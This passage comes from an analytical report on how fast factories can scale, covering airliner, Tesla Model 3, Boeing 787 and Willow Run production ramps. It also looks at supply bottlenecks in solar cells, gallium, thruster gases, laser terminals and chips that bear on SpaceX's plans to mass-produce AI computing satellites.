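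Carmakers save time on testing, too. They crash a few prototypes, measure samples of parts, and check each finished car for a few minutes. This is possible because they have learned from thousands of identical cars which faults to expect. By contrast, SpaceX fires every new Merlin and Raptor before flight, jet engine makers run each engine in a test cell, and aircraft makers fly every jet before delivery. Starlink testing is the closest to carmakers' practice, because SpaceX leaves some of it until the satellites are in orbit. Amazon has also shortened its satellite checks.

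Of these production lines, Redmond's uses methods closest to those of a car plant. It completes a unit every two hours and 24 minutes on average, a shorter interval than for either airliner or the LEAP engine, but 144 times as long as the car plant's.

### Full order books and slow growth

Large order backlogs have not been enough to make airliner production rise quickly. At the end of September 2026, Airbus had 9,310 jets on order, nearly 11 years' work at its planned 2026 rate, and Boeing had more than 6,300. Yet Airbus's 2026 target of 870 deliveries is only slightly above the 863 it delivered in 2019, according to trend.at's *Airbus peilt Rekordjahr trotz schwachem Sommer* (2026).

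The pandemic explains much of the lost time, but not the delays since. In late 2023 Airbus was still aiming for 75 A320s a month in 2026, according to FlightGlobal. A year later, Airbus (2024) gave the date as 2027. It now expects to build 70 to 75 a month by the end of 2027 and a steady 75 after that. Its target for the smaller A220 has gone from 14 a month in 2026 to 13 in 2028. The target for the larger A350, 12 a month in 2028, has not changed since 2024.

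Boeing had hoped to raise 737 output from 42 a month to 47 last summer, an increase of 12%, but it couldn't make wings fast enough, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026). Boeing now says it will need until 2027 to show that it can sustain 47, and it plans to reach 52 in the second half of that year. Reaching 52 will require a new assembly line in service, steady wing production and enough fuselages from its Wichita plant. Boeing also has reason to be careful, because Reuters has linked its past quality problems to raising rates too quickly, EconoTimes notes.

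LEAP engine production shows that output can grow faster when suppliers deliver more parts. Deliveries rose by 28% in 2025, a rate that would double output in 2.8 years. GE Aerospace said material from its priority suppliers had increased by more than 40%. Growth has since slowed, and deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 were only 5% higher than a year earlier.

Airliner production is probably too pessimistic a guide to satellite production. A serious fault in a jet can kill everyone on board, so manufacturers and regulators check far more of the work. A faulty Starlink satellite costs SpaceX less than a million dollars, and the company can change the design without the certification an aircraft maker would need. A Starship that carries people would be much closer to an airliner in this respect.

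### Satellites "at the scale of automotive manufacturing"

In its registration statement, SpaceX predicts that it alone will build satellites "at the scale of automotive manufacturing". It gives no number or date, but the prediction appears in a discussion of its planned AI computing satellites, so its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of them a year is a reasonable yardstick. SpaceX expects early models to supply 100 kilowatts of computing power, at about 100 kilowatts per metric ton, so each would weigh around a ton. Reaching 100 gigawatts would then take a million satellites a year, or one every 32 seconds.

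That would be the scale of car manufacturing, equal to the output of about four of the car plants in the table by number of units, or between two and three by mass. It is still far below the output of the largest carmakers. Toyota built 11.2 million vehicles in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Toyota Keeps Title as Top Carmaker With Record Sales in 2025* (2026).

Redmond's present output is much further from the goal. A million metric tons a year is 478 times what the factory makes now, or almost nine doublings. Its output by mass doubled every two years between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace it would reach the goal in about 18 years. But much of that growth came from switching to a heavier satellite, and output by mass has barely risen since 2024. SpaceX says that 10 gigawatts a year would already be commercially attractive. That would require about 48 times Redmond's current output by mass,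 which would take about 11 years at the same pace.

Cost is a bigger obstacle than the mass of material. At $1,100 a kilogram, a million metric tons of satellites a year would cost $1.1 trillion, more than a third of the global car market. Experience should lower the price. SpaceX has built very roughly 6,000 metric tons of Starlink satellites so far, and eight doublings would bring the total to 1.5 million. If each doubling cut the cost by 10% to 15%, as is typical for rocket engines and structures, the price would fall to between $300 and $470 a kilogram. That would still be $300 billion to $470 billion a year, before the extra cost of AI processors. SpaceX would also need simpler designs or much cheaper parts.

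Two of SpaceX's other plans for these satellites are also hard to combine with car production methods. The company promises rapid upgrades so that each batch can carry the latest processors, whereas a car production line depends on a stable design. Keeping the satellite's body the same and changing only the computing hardware might largely solve this. SpaceX also plans to test the processors extensively on the ground, because nobody will repair them in orbit. If it ran each satellite's processors at full power for one day, a factory making a million satellites a year would have 2,740 sets on test at any time. They would draw 274 megawatts, over a quarter of the power of the company's two large AI data centres.

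SpaceX already makes one product in numbers comparable to a carmaker's. It built 3.9 million Starlink terminal kits in 2024 and has cut their average manufacturing cost by about 59% since 2022. The terminals are better evidence than the satellites that SpaceX can run a very fast production line, but they are much simpler to build than satellites, and customers can return faulty ones.

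## Why factory ramps run late, and when they do not

Airbus and Boeing have struggled to speed up lines that already make hundreds of jets a year. Speeding up a new line is even harder, because its machines are new and its workers and suppliers have little practice. Tesla once took 11 months to reach a weekly output it had promised to reach within five.

### How a ramp works

A line cannot run faster than its slowest station. If 19 stations can each handle 60 units an hour and the twentieth can handle ten, the line makes only ten an hour. Once engineers fix the slow station, another becomes the slowest. They may not know in advance which one it will be, because no station has yet had to run at full speed for long.

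Small fault rates at individual stations also add up. Suppose each unit passes through 20 stations in series, and each station does its job correctly 98% of the time. If the faults are independent, about 67% of units (0.98^20) come through without a fault, and the other third need repair. To get 95% of units through without a fault, each station would have to do its job correctly 99.7% of the time.

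Breakdowns also compound across stations. If each of 20 stations works 98% of the time and any stoppage halts the whole line, the line runs about 67% of the time. Keeping half-finished units between stations lets the other stations keep working when one stops briefly, but the units take up space, and a fault may spread to many of them before anyone notices.

This arithmetic also explains why output can stay low for months while engineers make steady progress. If they halve every station's fault rate each month, starting from 20%, the share of good units rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and then 88%. The share follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off.

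Faulty units pile up when the repair crew can't keep pace with them. If a line starts 100 units a day, 33 need repair and the crew can fix 20, 260 units will be waiting after 20 working days. Missing parts have a similar effect. If a product needs 1,000 different parts and each is in stock 99.9% of the time, all of them will be in stock only 37% of the time. The factory can start the unit anyway, but workers may later have to remove other parts to fit the missing one.

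### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla started building the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in July 2017. The next month, Tesla (2017) told shareholders that it expected to build just over 1,500 by the end of September and to reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It planned to make 10,000 a week at some point in 2018, and Musk said people should have "zero concern" about that figure, according to Electrek's *Tesla Model 3* (2017).

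The averages below are quarterly totals divided by 13 weeks, except for the third quarter of 2018, which uses Tesla's own average, excluding planned shutdowns.

| Quarter | Plan | Average per week | Best reported week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | just over 1,500 in the quarter | 20 | no figure |
| Q4 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end | 187 | no figure |
| Q1 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end, later cut to 2,500 | 751 | 2,020 |
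| Q2 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end | 2,198 | 5,031 |
| Q3 2018 | 6,000 a week by late August | 4,300 | no figure |
| Q2 2019 | 10,000 a week (original plan for 2018) | 5,579 | no figure |
| Q3 2019 | 10,000 a week (original plan for 2018) | 6,141 | no figure |

Average output doubled about every seven weeks between the last quarter of 2017 and the second quarter of 2018. Over the year to the third quarter of 2019, it grew at a rate that would take almost two years to double it.

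The first bottleneck was at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, on the line that packages cells into modules, four for each car. Tesla (2017) reported that by November 2017 the paint, stamping, seat and drive-unit lines had each made parts for more than 1,000 cars a week in short bursts, and that body welding and final assembly had managed about 500. The slower module line still limited how many cars Tesla could finish. Suppliers had built key parts of the first two of the line's four zones, and Tesla had to take over and redesign both zones. Musk told analysts that a subcontractor had "really dropped the ball", according to RenewEconomy.

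Tesla improved the original line and added partly automated ones, which largely cleared this bottleneck by the following May. On the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said the time to make a battery pack had fallen from seven hours to under 70 minutes in three weeks. He also described a robot that used a vision system to place fibreglass mats on top of the packs. It often misplaced mats or failed to pick them up, which kept stopping the line. When Tesla tested a car without the mat, the cabin was no noisier, so the mats were unnecessary.

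General assembly, where parts go into the painted body, then became the main constraint. Tesla had designed the line to rely on hundreds of robotic lifters for parts, but they broke down too often. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan* gives the number of lifters as 500. If each worked 99.9% of the time and any failure stopped the line, the line would run only 61% of the time.

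In June 2018 Tesla built a second assembly line in a tent outside the factory, partly from spare parts. Fortune (2018) reported Musk's statement that this took three weeks. The layout resembled that of the line Tesla already used for its older models. Tesla built 5,031 Model 3s in the last seven days of June, and Tesla (2018) credited the tent with about 20% of them.

That week was a peak. Tesla made about 5,000 cars a week for several weeks in July, but it did not average that rate over a full quarter until the second quarter of 2019, when it built 72,531, according to InsideEVs (2019).

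### Haste, or robots that could not see well enough

Musk admitted in April 2018 that Tesla had relied too heavily on robots (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*).

One explanation is that Tesla automated too fast. Tesla (2018) said it had added "too much automation too quickly". A supplier told Bloomberg Businessweek that Tesla had expected to take 28 months to reach mass production, then cut 15 months from the schedule after receiving a large number of deposits. Michelle Hill, a manufacturing consultant, told the magazine that Toyota would never try out a new manufacturing system and a new workforce on a new car. Most of the automation eventually worked, and stamping, body welding, painting and battery-pack assembly all stayed highly automated, using robots of the same generation.

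The other explanation is that the robots of 2017 lacked the perception and judgement for some of the work. Fortune reported that they were bad at bolting down seats and connecting wiring, so people took over. Wires and fibreglass mats bend, so a robot that repeats a fixed movement will often miss them. According to Fortune, Musk said at Tesla's annual meeting in June 2018 that one of the company's biggest mistakes was automating tasks that are "super easy for a person to do" but hard for a robot.

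Haste probably explains more of the delay than the limits of the robots do. The module line held up production for longest, mainly because of equipment that Tesla had to redesign. The lifters were unreliable, which better robot vision would not have fixed. The limits of the robots better explain why people kept certain jobs in general assembly. Tesla also had little to gain from automating those jobs, since Tesla (2018) put general assembly at about 3% of the car's cost, excluding components.

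Robots now in development may handle wiring much better, but a new line with hundreds of them would still need time to become reliable. An engineer or AI system questioning whether the car needed the mats would have saved more time than a robot with better vision.

Tesla also looks less late against its original schedule than against the compressed one. If the accelerated date for mass production was the end of 2017, the original date was around March 2019. Tesla had its first 5,000-car week nine months before that and averaged 5,000 a week from the month after that first week. The comparison is rough, because the supplier may have meant something else by mass production, but it suggests the original schedule was about right.

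### Boeing's 787

Boeing's trouble with the 787, a long-range jet made largely of carbon composites, began with its suppliers. The company gave about 50 partners much of the design and manufacturing work and built less than 40% of the plane itself, according to Assembly Magazine. The nose came from Kansas, the rear fuselage from South Carolina, another section from Italy and the wing structures from Japan, according to MIT Technology Review. Boeing wanted these sections to arrive at Everett, near Seattle, with most of their systems already installed, so its own mechanics would have little left to do.

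The first 787 was a partly empty shell when Boeing showed it to the public on 8 July 2007. AviationPros' *First 787 still missing parts* (2007) reported that mechanics afterwards removed the engines, doors and tail fin to install what was missing inside. Temporary fasteners held parts of the plane together, according to Supply Chain Digest's *For Want of a Bolt*. Permanent fasteners were scarce across the industry, and Boeing's partners worsened the shortage by ordering them separately and on different schedules. One nose section left a 0.3-inch gap where it met the cabin.

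Boeing (2008) blamed further delays on work that "traveled" from its suppliers to Everett. Mechanics there had to finish each section inside a nearly complete aircraft, where they had less room and other work got in the way. In April 2010 Boeing asked suppliers to hold their sections for 24 working days and finish them before shipping them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 787 flights could be delayed*. Other causes of delay had less to do with the supply of parts, including a strike in 2008 and the need to reinforce a weak area where the wing joins the body.

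FlightGlobal reported that in October 2007 Boeing still planned to deliver the first 787 at the end of 2008 and to build ten a month in 2010. Boeing delivered the first one in September 2011. Boeing (2014) announced the first aircraft built at ten a month on 24 January 2014. Getting from first delivery to that rate took 28 months, compared with 13 to 24 in the 2007 plan. The first delivery was 33 months late, so most of the delay came before deliveries began.

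Boeing had kept building 787s in the meantime, and the unfinished work piled up. When it raised the rate to seven a month in May 2013, partly by using a temporary extra line, it had built 114 and delivered 50, according to Travel Agent Central. Some of the 64 undelivered jets were test aircraft, and regulators had grounded the 787 for more than three months that year after battery fires. By January 2014, the number built but not delivered had fallen to 40.

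Boeing reached its planned rate for the 787 but did not sustain it. It delivered 145 787s in 2018, or 12 a month, but halted deliveries for most of the period from late 2020 to August 2022 after finding faults that included tiny gaps between fuselage sections. Its target for 2026 is 90 to 100, about a third below the 2018 figure, according to CAPA's *Boeing continuing to target between 90 and 100 deliveries of 787 aircraft*. It delivered four in August, down from nine a year earlier (Catchpole (2026), *Boeing August deliveries dip as 787 handovers fall*).

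### A bomber an hour at Willow Run

Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, started badly but later met its target. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, proposed building four-engine B-24 heavy bombers at a rate of one an hour. Ford began building the plant that spring. Critics were calling it "Will It Run" by the end of 1942, when it had finished fewer than 60 bombers.

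Ford had made hard steel dies to press many of the parts, as it did for cars. Such dies are worth their cost over a long run of identical parts, but the Army kept changing the design. The plant was also short of workers. Few people lived nearby, rationing of petrol and tyres made commuting difficult, and the armed forces drafted many of the men Ford had trained.

In 1943 the Army began grouping its design changes into batches, and separate centres made the urgent changes after the bombers had left the factory. Ford moved some of Willow Run's work to other plants, where it could find workers. At its peak in 1944, Willow Run finished more than 400 bombers a month, about one for every hour it operated. It built nearly 8,700 in all, including roughly 1,900 shipped as kits.

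Wartime money and powers helped Ford a great deal. The federal government paid for the factory and bought everything it made, so Ford did not have to worry about demand. Officials decided who received scarce aluminium and machine tools. They also stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed engineers, suppliers and equipment across the industry. Even so, the factory took about 18 months to get from its first bombers to one an hour, because workers had to learn the job and engineers had to correct the tooling.

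### Promised and actual times

The table counts months from the date of each promise. It includes Tesla's Shanghai plant, which opened early. In August 2018 Tesla expected the plant's first cars in about three years, but it broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of that December.

| Line and date of promise | Milestone | Promised, months | Actual, months | Actual ÷ promised |
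|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3, August 2017 | 5,000 in one week | 5 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Model 3, August 2017 | 5,000 a week, averaged over a quarter | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Model 3, August 2017 | 10,000 in one week | 17 | not reached after 26 | over 1.5 |
| Boeing 787, October 2007 | ten a month | 27 to 39 | 75 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Boeing 787, August 2009 | ten a month | about 51 | 53 | 1.0 |
| Tesla Shanghai, August 2018 | first cars | about 36 | 17 | 0.5 |
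| Willow Run, January 1941 | one an hour | no figure | about 38 | no figure |

The table is not a representative sample, so it does not show that factories generally take twice as long as planned. The Model 3 and the 787 are well documented because they were late, and few people write about a line that reached its rate on schedule. Selection also makes delays look shorter, because the table has no ratio for a factory that was cancelled before it reached its planned rate. Targets without a date, such as the two to four Raptors a day that Musk announced in 2021, have no ratio either.

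How late a ramp appears depends just as much on which forecast it is measured against. Boeing was years late by its 2007 plan but almost on time by its August 2009 plan, which forecast ten aircraft a month in late 2013. By August 2009, the company already knew about most of its problems. A fair estimate would select factories before anyone knew how they would turn out and use the first public date for each.

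The few cases here suggest that novelty slows a ramp. Tesla and Boeing missed their target dates when the product, the process and much of the supply chain were all new. Tesla's Shanghai factory ramped up quickly because the company already knew how to make the car and had help from the local authorities. The tent line also copied a familiar layout. Shanghai may be the better guide for an industry that grows mainly by copying factories that already work, although the first factory of each kind would still go through a ramp like the Model 3's. Amazon's satellite plant at Kirkland was a first factory, and it took about two years longer than reports had suggested to approach its planned rate.

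### Which delays better planning could remove

Many of the causes were mistakes that better engineering could have prevented. Tesla installed a mat the car didn't need. It also punched a hole for a front motor in every battery pack, then sealed the hole on cars that had no front motor. Boeing's partners could have pooled their fastener orders, and Boeing could have refused unfinished sections from the start. Software fixes can be quick. Doug Field, then Tesla's head of engineering, said on the May 2018 call that software changes alone had often made its lines much faster.

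Other delays come from physical lead times. Builders have to put up the factory, toolmakers have to cut the dies, and a new aircraft has to complete its flight tests. Boeing allowed eight months for the 787's flight tests and certification, but they took about 20. Some of that time went on correcting faults, but even a perfect aircraft would have had to fly the required tests. Recruiting and training workers also slowed Willow Run, though this would matter much less in a factory run by robots. Delays from strikes and permits depend on people outside the factory, and better engineering does little to shorten them.

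Mistakes delay a ramp most when correcting them requires new equipment. Tesla could stop using the mat at once, but clearing the module bottleneck took months because the company had to redesign two zones of the line and install extra, partly automated lines. Better planning would therefore save both the hours engineers spend on corrections and the wait for a second order of some machines, though the company would still have to wait for the first order. In Shanghai, where Tesla knew the car and had official support, nearly a year passed between breaking ground and delivering the first cars.

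## Components and materials that limit output

A factory whose machines all work still cannot build satellites faster than their parts arrive. If each satellite needs a quantity a of some part and the factory receives S of that part a week, the part allows S/a satellites a week. The production rate can be no higher than the smallest of these results:

output = min(S1/a1, S2/a2, S3/a3, …)

Suppose a plant receives enough reaction wheels each week for 70 satellites, enough solar panels for 80 and enough lasers for 100. It can build only 70 a week, and more lasers would not raise output. The owner wants to build 120 a week, and the lead time for extra supply is six months for wheels, 18 for panels and 12 for lasers. Ordering more of all three at once gets the plant to 120 in 18 months. If the owner orders more of each part only when it becomes the limit, output reaches 80 after six months, 100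 after two years and 120 after three.

Other buyers compete for the same parts and materials. World output of some of these items is so small that a single constellation could use it all.

### Solar cells

Many satellites get their power from gallium arsenide cells. Manufacturers make them by growing several thin semiconductor layers on a germanium wafer, and each layer absorbs different wavelengths of sunlight. *Advancing Space Power* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficiency of 32.6% for the newest cell from Spectrolab, a Boeing subsidiary with about 260 employees. Spectrolab and the German company AZUR SPACE dominate the market, according to *The Invisible Bottleneck* (Turner, 2026), and only a few smaller companies make similar cells.

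AZUR raised its capacity by 35% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and planned another 25% for the second half of 2026. Together these increases would multiply capacity by 2.2, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. The 2026 expansion includes more of the reactors that grow the semiconductor layers, which Turner considers the real limit on output. Spectrolab is automating the work done after the layers are grown. It expects a new welding machine to triple throughput, and a new adhesive cures in less than a tenth of the time the old one took. Faster assembly will raise output only if the reactors can supply enough cells.

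Starlink satellites use silicon solar cells from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSEC because gallium arsenide cells cost too much at Starlink's volume. Silicon cells are less efficient, so SpaceX made the panels bigger.

The market for satellite solar power is small without Starlink. The European Space Agency (ESA 2026) forecasts that European and Canadian suppliers can compete for 32 megawatts of it between 2024 and 2033, or 3.5% of the world total. Starlink accounts for 83% of that total. These figures imply about 76 megawatts a year for Starlink and 16 for all other satellites. Spectrolab has made 6.5 million multilayer solar cells in total. At 1.6 watts each, the average implied by ESA's forecast, those cells would produce about 10 megawatts, or seven weeks of Starlink's forecast demand.

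Gallium arsenide plants are correspondingly small. pv magazine reported that Sierra Space's new factory in Colorado has 100 staff and can make about 150 kilowatts of arrays a year. mPower, an American company that makes silicon modules for satellites, opened a line that can make one megawatt a year. isstracker.pl's *Automated satellite solar module production ramps up in New York* quotes mPower's chief executive as knowing of no larger line. Okandan (2026) called 100 megawatts a year feasible by the end of 2027 if customers want it. That would be at least a fiftyfold increase in a year, and so far it is only a plan. It is less far-fetched than it would be for gallium arsenide, because mPower uses standard silicon equipment.

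Radiation degrades silicon cells faster. The modules in Fraunhofer ISE's *Development of Shingle-Matrix Silicon PV Modules for LEO and GEO Satellites* keep 76% of their power after seven years in orbit, which is probably enough for a satellite that lasts five years.

### Gallium and germanium

If Starlink had used gallium arsenide cells, it might have run out of germanium. The germanium wafer under a cell is typically about 0.15 millimetres thick, so each kilowatt takes around 1.8 kilograms, not counting sawing waste. Supplying 76 megawatts a year would take about 140 metric tons. There is no reliable figure for world output, but the United States used an estimated 30 tons in 2021, according to *Germanium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Tolcin, 2026).

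Two companies, Umicore in Belgium and the state-linked China Germanium, supply most of the germanium wafers for space solar cells. Tolcin also lists a wafer maker in Utah, which relies on imported and recycled germanium. A cell contains far less gallium than germanium by weight, because the layers that contain gallium are only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. But China makes 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, and total consumption is under 1,000 tons a year.

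China began to require export licences for both metals in 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes.

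The suspension has done little to restore supply. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole, 2026) found that China's exports of raw gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered in 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April, more than three times its level at the start of 2025. New plants outside China will not reach full operation before mid-2027. Germanium also became scarcer, and its average price doubled in 2025 to $4,100 a kilogram.

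### Thruster gas

Xenon has long been the usual gas for electric thrusters because its heavy atoms give up an electron easily and pack densely into a tank. *Analysis of Electric Propulsion Propellant Type for Crewed Mars Missions* (Hurley, Simmonds and Hofer, 2025) puts world supply at 71 metric tons of xenon and 453 of krypton a year. A single crewed Mars mission using the design studied in the paper would need 250 tons of xenon. The paper puts American argon output alone at more than 700,000 tons in 1993.

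Xenon production is hard to scale because xenon is a by-product of separating liquefied air, which gas companies do mainly to sell oxygen and nitrogen. Air contains about 0.09 parts per million of xenon, so a plant that sold only xenon would lose money. According to Air Liquide's *Krypton / Xenon*, adding xenon extraction equipment is profitable only at very large plants that process more than 3,000 to 4,000 tons a day. gasworld's *The Rare Gases Market Report* counted about 85 plants worldwide with such equipment. Hurley and colleagues calculate that the United States would produce only 20 tons of xenon a year even if every air separation plant in the country extracted it.

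The first Starlink satellites used krypton as propellant, and SpaceX switched to argon with the V2 Mini in 2023. The propellant a satellite needs is roughly its mass times its change in speed over its life, divided by the exhaust speed. A 575-kilogram satellite that changes speed by 500 metres a second, with exhaust at 30 kilometres a second, needs about 10 kilograms. Doubling this for margin gives 20 kilograms of argon per satellite, or 73 tons a year at Redmond's present output. According to the personal blog leewynne.pages.dev, the krypton thruster has two thirds of the argon thruster's specific impulse, a measure of how much push an engine gets from each kilogram of propellant, so the same satellites would need about 110 tons of krypton a year, almost a quarter of world supply. A similar amount of xenon would exceed world supply by half.

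### Laser terminals, reaction wheels and chips

The US Space Development Agency (SDA), which buys satellites for a military network in low orbit, has struggled to get enough laser terminals. The 21 Lockheed Martin satellites launched for it on 15 October 2025 each carried three terminals instead of the planned four, according to isstracker.pl's *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagons proliferated constellation*. The German company Tesat supplied 42 of the 63 terminals. The satellites still work, but they can pass less data to one another.

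The Space Development Agency (SDA) was 21 laser communication terminals short. SpaceX makes that many for Starlink in less than a day and had more than 23,000 in orbit by the end of March 2026.

The comparison is a little unfair to SDA's suppliers, because SpaceX's lasers need to connect only to one another. SDA buys from several companies to avoid depending on one, so each company's terminals have to work with the others. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that supply chain problems caused much of the delay to the agency's first satellites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found that those satellites launched in 2023 instead of 2022 and still had not fully demonstrated the laser links. It recommended that SDA prove the technology before investing in more of it.

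Reaction wheels, by contrast, contain ordinary materials. Each is a small flywheel on an electric motor, and a Starlink satellite has four, so the Redmond factory uses about 14,600 a year. Perhaps a dozen companies sell them, mostly in small numbers. The hard part is making bearings that run smoothly for years in a vacuum. Makers also run each wheel for a while before shipping it. A new production line might take about a year to set up.

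Radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory or destroy the chip. A handful of companies make hardened processors that withstand it, which can cost more than $100,000 each. SpaceX designs its own chips for Starlink and builds radiation protection into the satellite as a whole. In low orbits, where radiation is milder, engineers can often use fairly ordinary chips with error correction, backups and automatic restarts. The chip industry produces far more of these than satellites need.

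For AI satellites, the supply of processors and memory could limit output. If each processor and its memory together use one kilowatt, SpaceX would need 100 million processors a year to meet its goal of 100 gigawatts a year. By comparison, its two large data centres together have about one gigawatt of computing power. TSMC makes most advanced processors, and three companies make most memory. A new chip factory usually takes at least three years to build and bring to full production.

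### Metals, printers and solid propellant

For rockets, the difficulty is usually in shaping the metal. The table gives round figures for the main inputs.

| Input | Need | World output per year | Makers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel | up to 400 metric tons per Starship and booster | about 60 million metric tons | dozens of mills | months, at existing mills |
| Nickel alloys | at most 1.7 metric tons per Raptor 3 | over 3.5 million metric tons of nickel | about ten for the best alloys | 2 to 3 years for melting furnaces |
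| Large castings and forgings | varies with the design | no reliable total | a few large groups | 1 to 3 years |
| Metal printers | 72 machines for one Raptor a day (see below) | a few thousand machines | dozens | about a year |
| Ammonium perchlorate | none for Falcon 9 or Starship | no reliable total | few in each country | 1 to 2 years |

Turbopumps need nickel alloys that mills melt in a vacuum, sometimes two or three times, to remove impurities. Nickel is plentiful, but mills have a limited number of vacuum furnaces, and jet engine makers want the same alloys and use the same foundries and forges. A foundry can take a year to make tooling for a large new part, pour trial castings and get one approved. The largest forging presses are even scarcer, and two of the biggest in the United States date from the 1950s.

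3D printing avoids some of these queues. Suppose half of a Raptor 3's 1.7 tons is printed, at half a kilogram of metal an hour. Each engine then takes about 1,720 hours, or 72 days, on one machine, so making one engine a day requires 72 machines. SpaceX could buy that many without straining the world market.

Solid motors depend on fewer suppliers. Ammonium perchlorate provides the oxygen for burning and makes up about 70% of a typical solid propellant, and for years one company made nearly all of the American supply. In 1988 explosions destroyed one of the country's two perchlorate plants, in Nevada, and its owner had a replacement running in Utah a little over a year later. If propellant makes up half the mass of a PAC-3 interceptor, building 2,000 a year would take about 210 tons of perchlorate. One launch of NASA's Space Launch System burns roughly four times as much, so adding or cancelling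 a few Moon flights could change demand at a perchlorate plant more than a missile order would.

### Starlink's output multiplied by 100

At a hundred times its present rate, Redmond would make 364,000 satellites a year. The table compares what those satellites would need with current world production. It includes krypton, xenon and gallium arsenide cells to show what would have been needed if SpaceX had kept to the industry's usual choices. The silicon figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Is SpaceX & Tesla 100-Gigawatt/Year US Solar System Production Plan Realistic?* (2026).

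| Input | Need per year at 100 times | Present supply per year | Need as a share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 7,300 metric tons | over 700,000 metric tons | about 1% |
| Krypton | 11,000 metric tons | 453 metric tons | 24 times |
| Xenon | 11,000 metric tons | 71 metric tons | 150 times |
| Silicon cells | 7.6 gigawatts | 627 gigawatts (Chinese modules, 2024) | about 1% |
| Gallium arsenide cells | 7.6 gigawatts | at most about 16 megawatts | over 470 times |
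| Laser terminals | 1.1 million | about 11,000 at SpaceX, far fewer elsewhere | about 100 times |
| Reaction wheels | 1.5 million | about 15,000 for Starlink, far fewer elsewhere | about 100 times |

The supply of gallium arsenide cells is inferred from ESA's forecast of demand for everything except Starlink, some of which will also use silicon.

Bulk materials would not limit output. The satellites would weigh 209,000 tons, and even if they were solid aluminium, they would use only about 0.3% of world aluminium output. Antennas look manageable too. At five customer antennas per satellite, SpaceX would need 1.8 million phased arrays a year, compared with the 3.9 million it built into terminal kits in 2024. Satellite antennas are bigger and more complex, but the company clearly has access to enough chips.

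Hardly anyone except satellite makers buys the lasers and reaction wheels that satellites use, so production of both would have to grow by about the same factor as satellite production. Neither contains anything especially rare, so the lead time is mainly the time it takes to build and staff more factories.

Launching the satellites would take about 2,090 Starship flights at 100 tons each. If SpaceX discarded every vehicle, it would need 81,600 Raptors and up to 840,000 tons of stainless steel a year. The steel would be only 1.4% of world production, but the number of engines would be more than 600 times the minimum rate the 2026 flights imply. If every stage flew ten times, 8,160 engines a year would be enough. Printing half of each engine would require about 1,600 printers, a large share of a year's world production, though SpaceX would have to buy them only once.

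### What SpaceX gains by making its own parts

Starlink's lasers are good evidence that making parts in-house can work, because SpaceX didn't have to wait for suppliers that served a much smaller market. But a shortage in the roughly 20% of Starship that SpaceX buys can still stop production, and a company that makes its own parts still has to buy the machines and materials to make them.

Access to manufacturing machines may limit the output of solar cells. In May 2026, permit filings described a two-floor SpaceX plant in Bastrop that would make five gigawatts of cells a year on each floor, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026). SpaceX said in its registration statement that it expected no material shortage of space solar panels. That may be right, but the company still needed machines to make the cells, and many of the leading suppliers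 of those machines are Chinese.

Musk's companies had already been looking to buy equipment in China. By April, however, Reuters (2026) reported that the Chinese government was considering curbs on exports of solar manufacturing equipment. In July, SpaceX was telling its suppliers to keep Chinese equipment and staff off the production lines that served it, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX被曝“一刀切”中国因素* (2026), which cited Nikkei Asia. In October, Newsquawk's *Chinese government has blocked exports of high-end solar manufacturing equipment* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that China had stopped Suzhou Maxwell from shipping this solar equipment to Tesla.

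SpaceX ordered solar equipment from Singulus, a German machine maker with 325 employees. EconoTimes' *Singulus Secures SpaceX Solar Equipment Order Worth More Than €60 Million* (2026) reports that the first line is due in the first half of 2027 and that SpaceX had lent Singulus nearly €23 million. Musk said SpaceX had ordered equipment for 100 gigawatts a year. Singulus confirmed one line and plans for more, and it mentioned more than 100 gigawatts without saying whether that was per year.

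The first solar cell production line that Singulus is to build for SpaceX is worth more than Singulus's total revenue in 2025, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Musk Says SpaceX Has Ordered 100 GW a Year of Solar Manufacturing*. If each line can make one gigawatt of cells a year, SpaceX would need 100 of them to reach Musk's figure of 100 GW a year. Singulus would have to expand enormously to build them, and its suppliers would have to expand too.

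Further up the supply chain, Tesla plans a $3.1 billion plant in Texas to make polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) describes an application for a tax break, so construction may not start for some time.

Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX plans with Tesla and Intel, is at an even earlier stage. Its goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what SpaceX hopes to launch. According to S&P Global, Musk argues that his companies will need more chips than the world makes. But *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (Electrek, 2026) points out that neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project, and that the companies have not agreed on a timetable or budget. SpaceX's plan covers masks, logic chips, memory and packaging. It does not mention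 building the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, so Terafab would presumably have to buy them.

### When high prices bring substitutes

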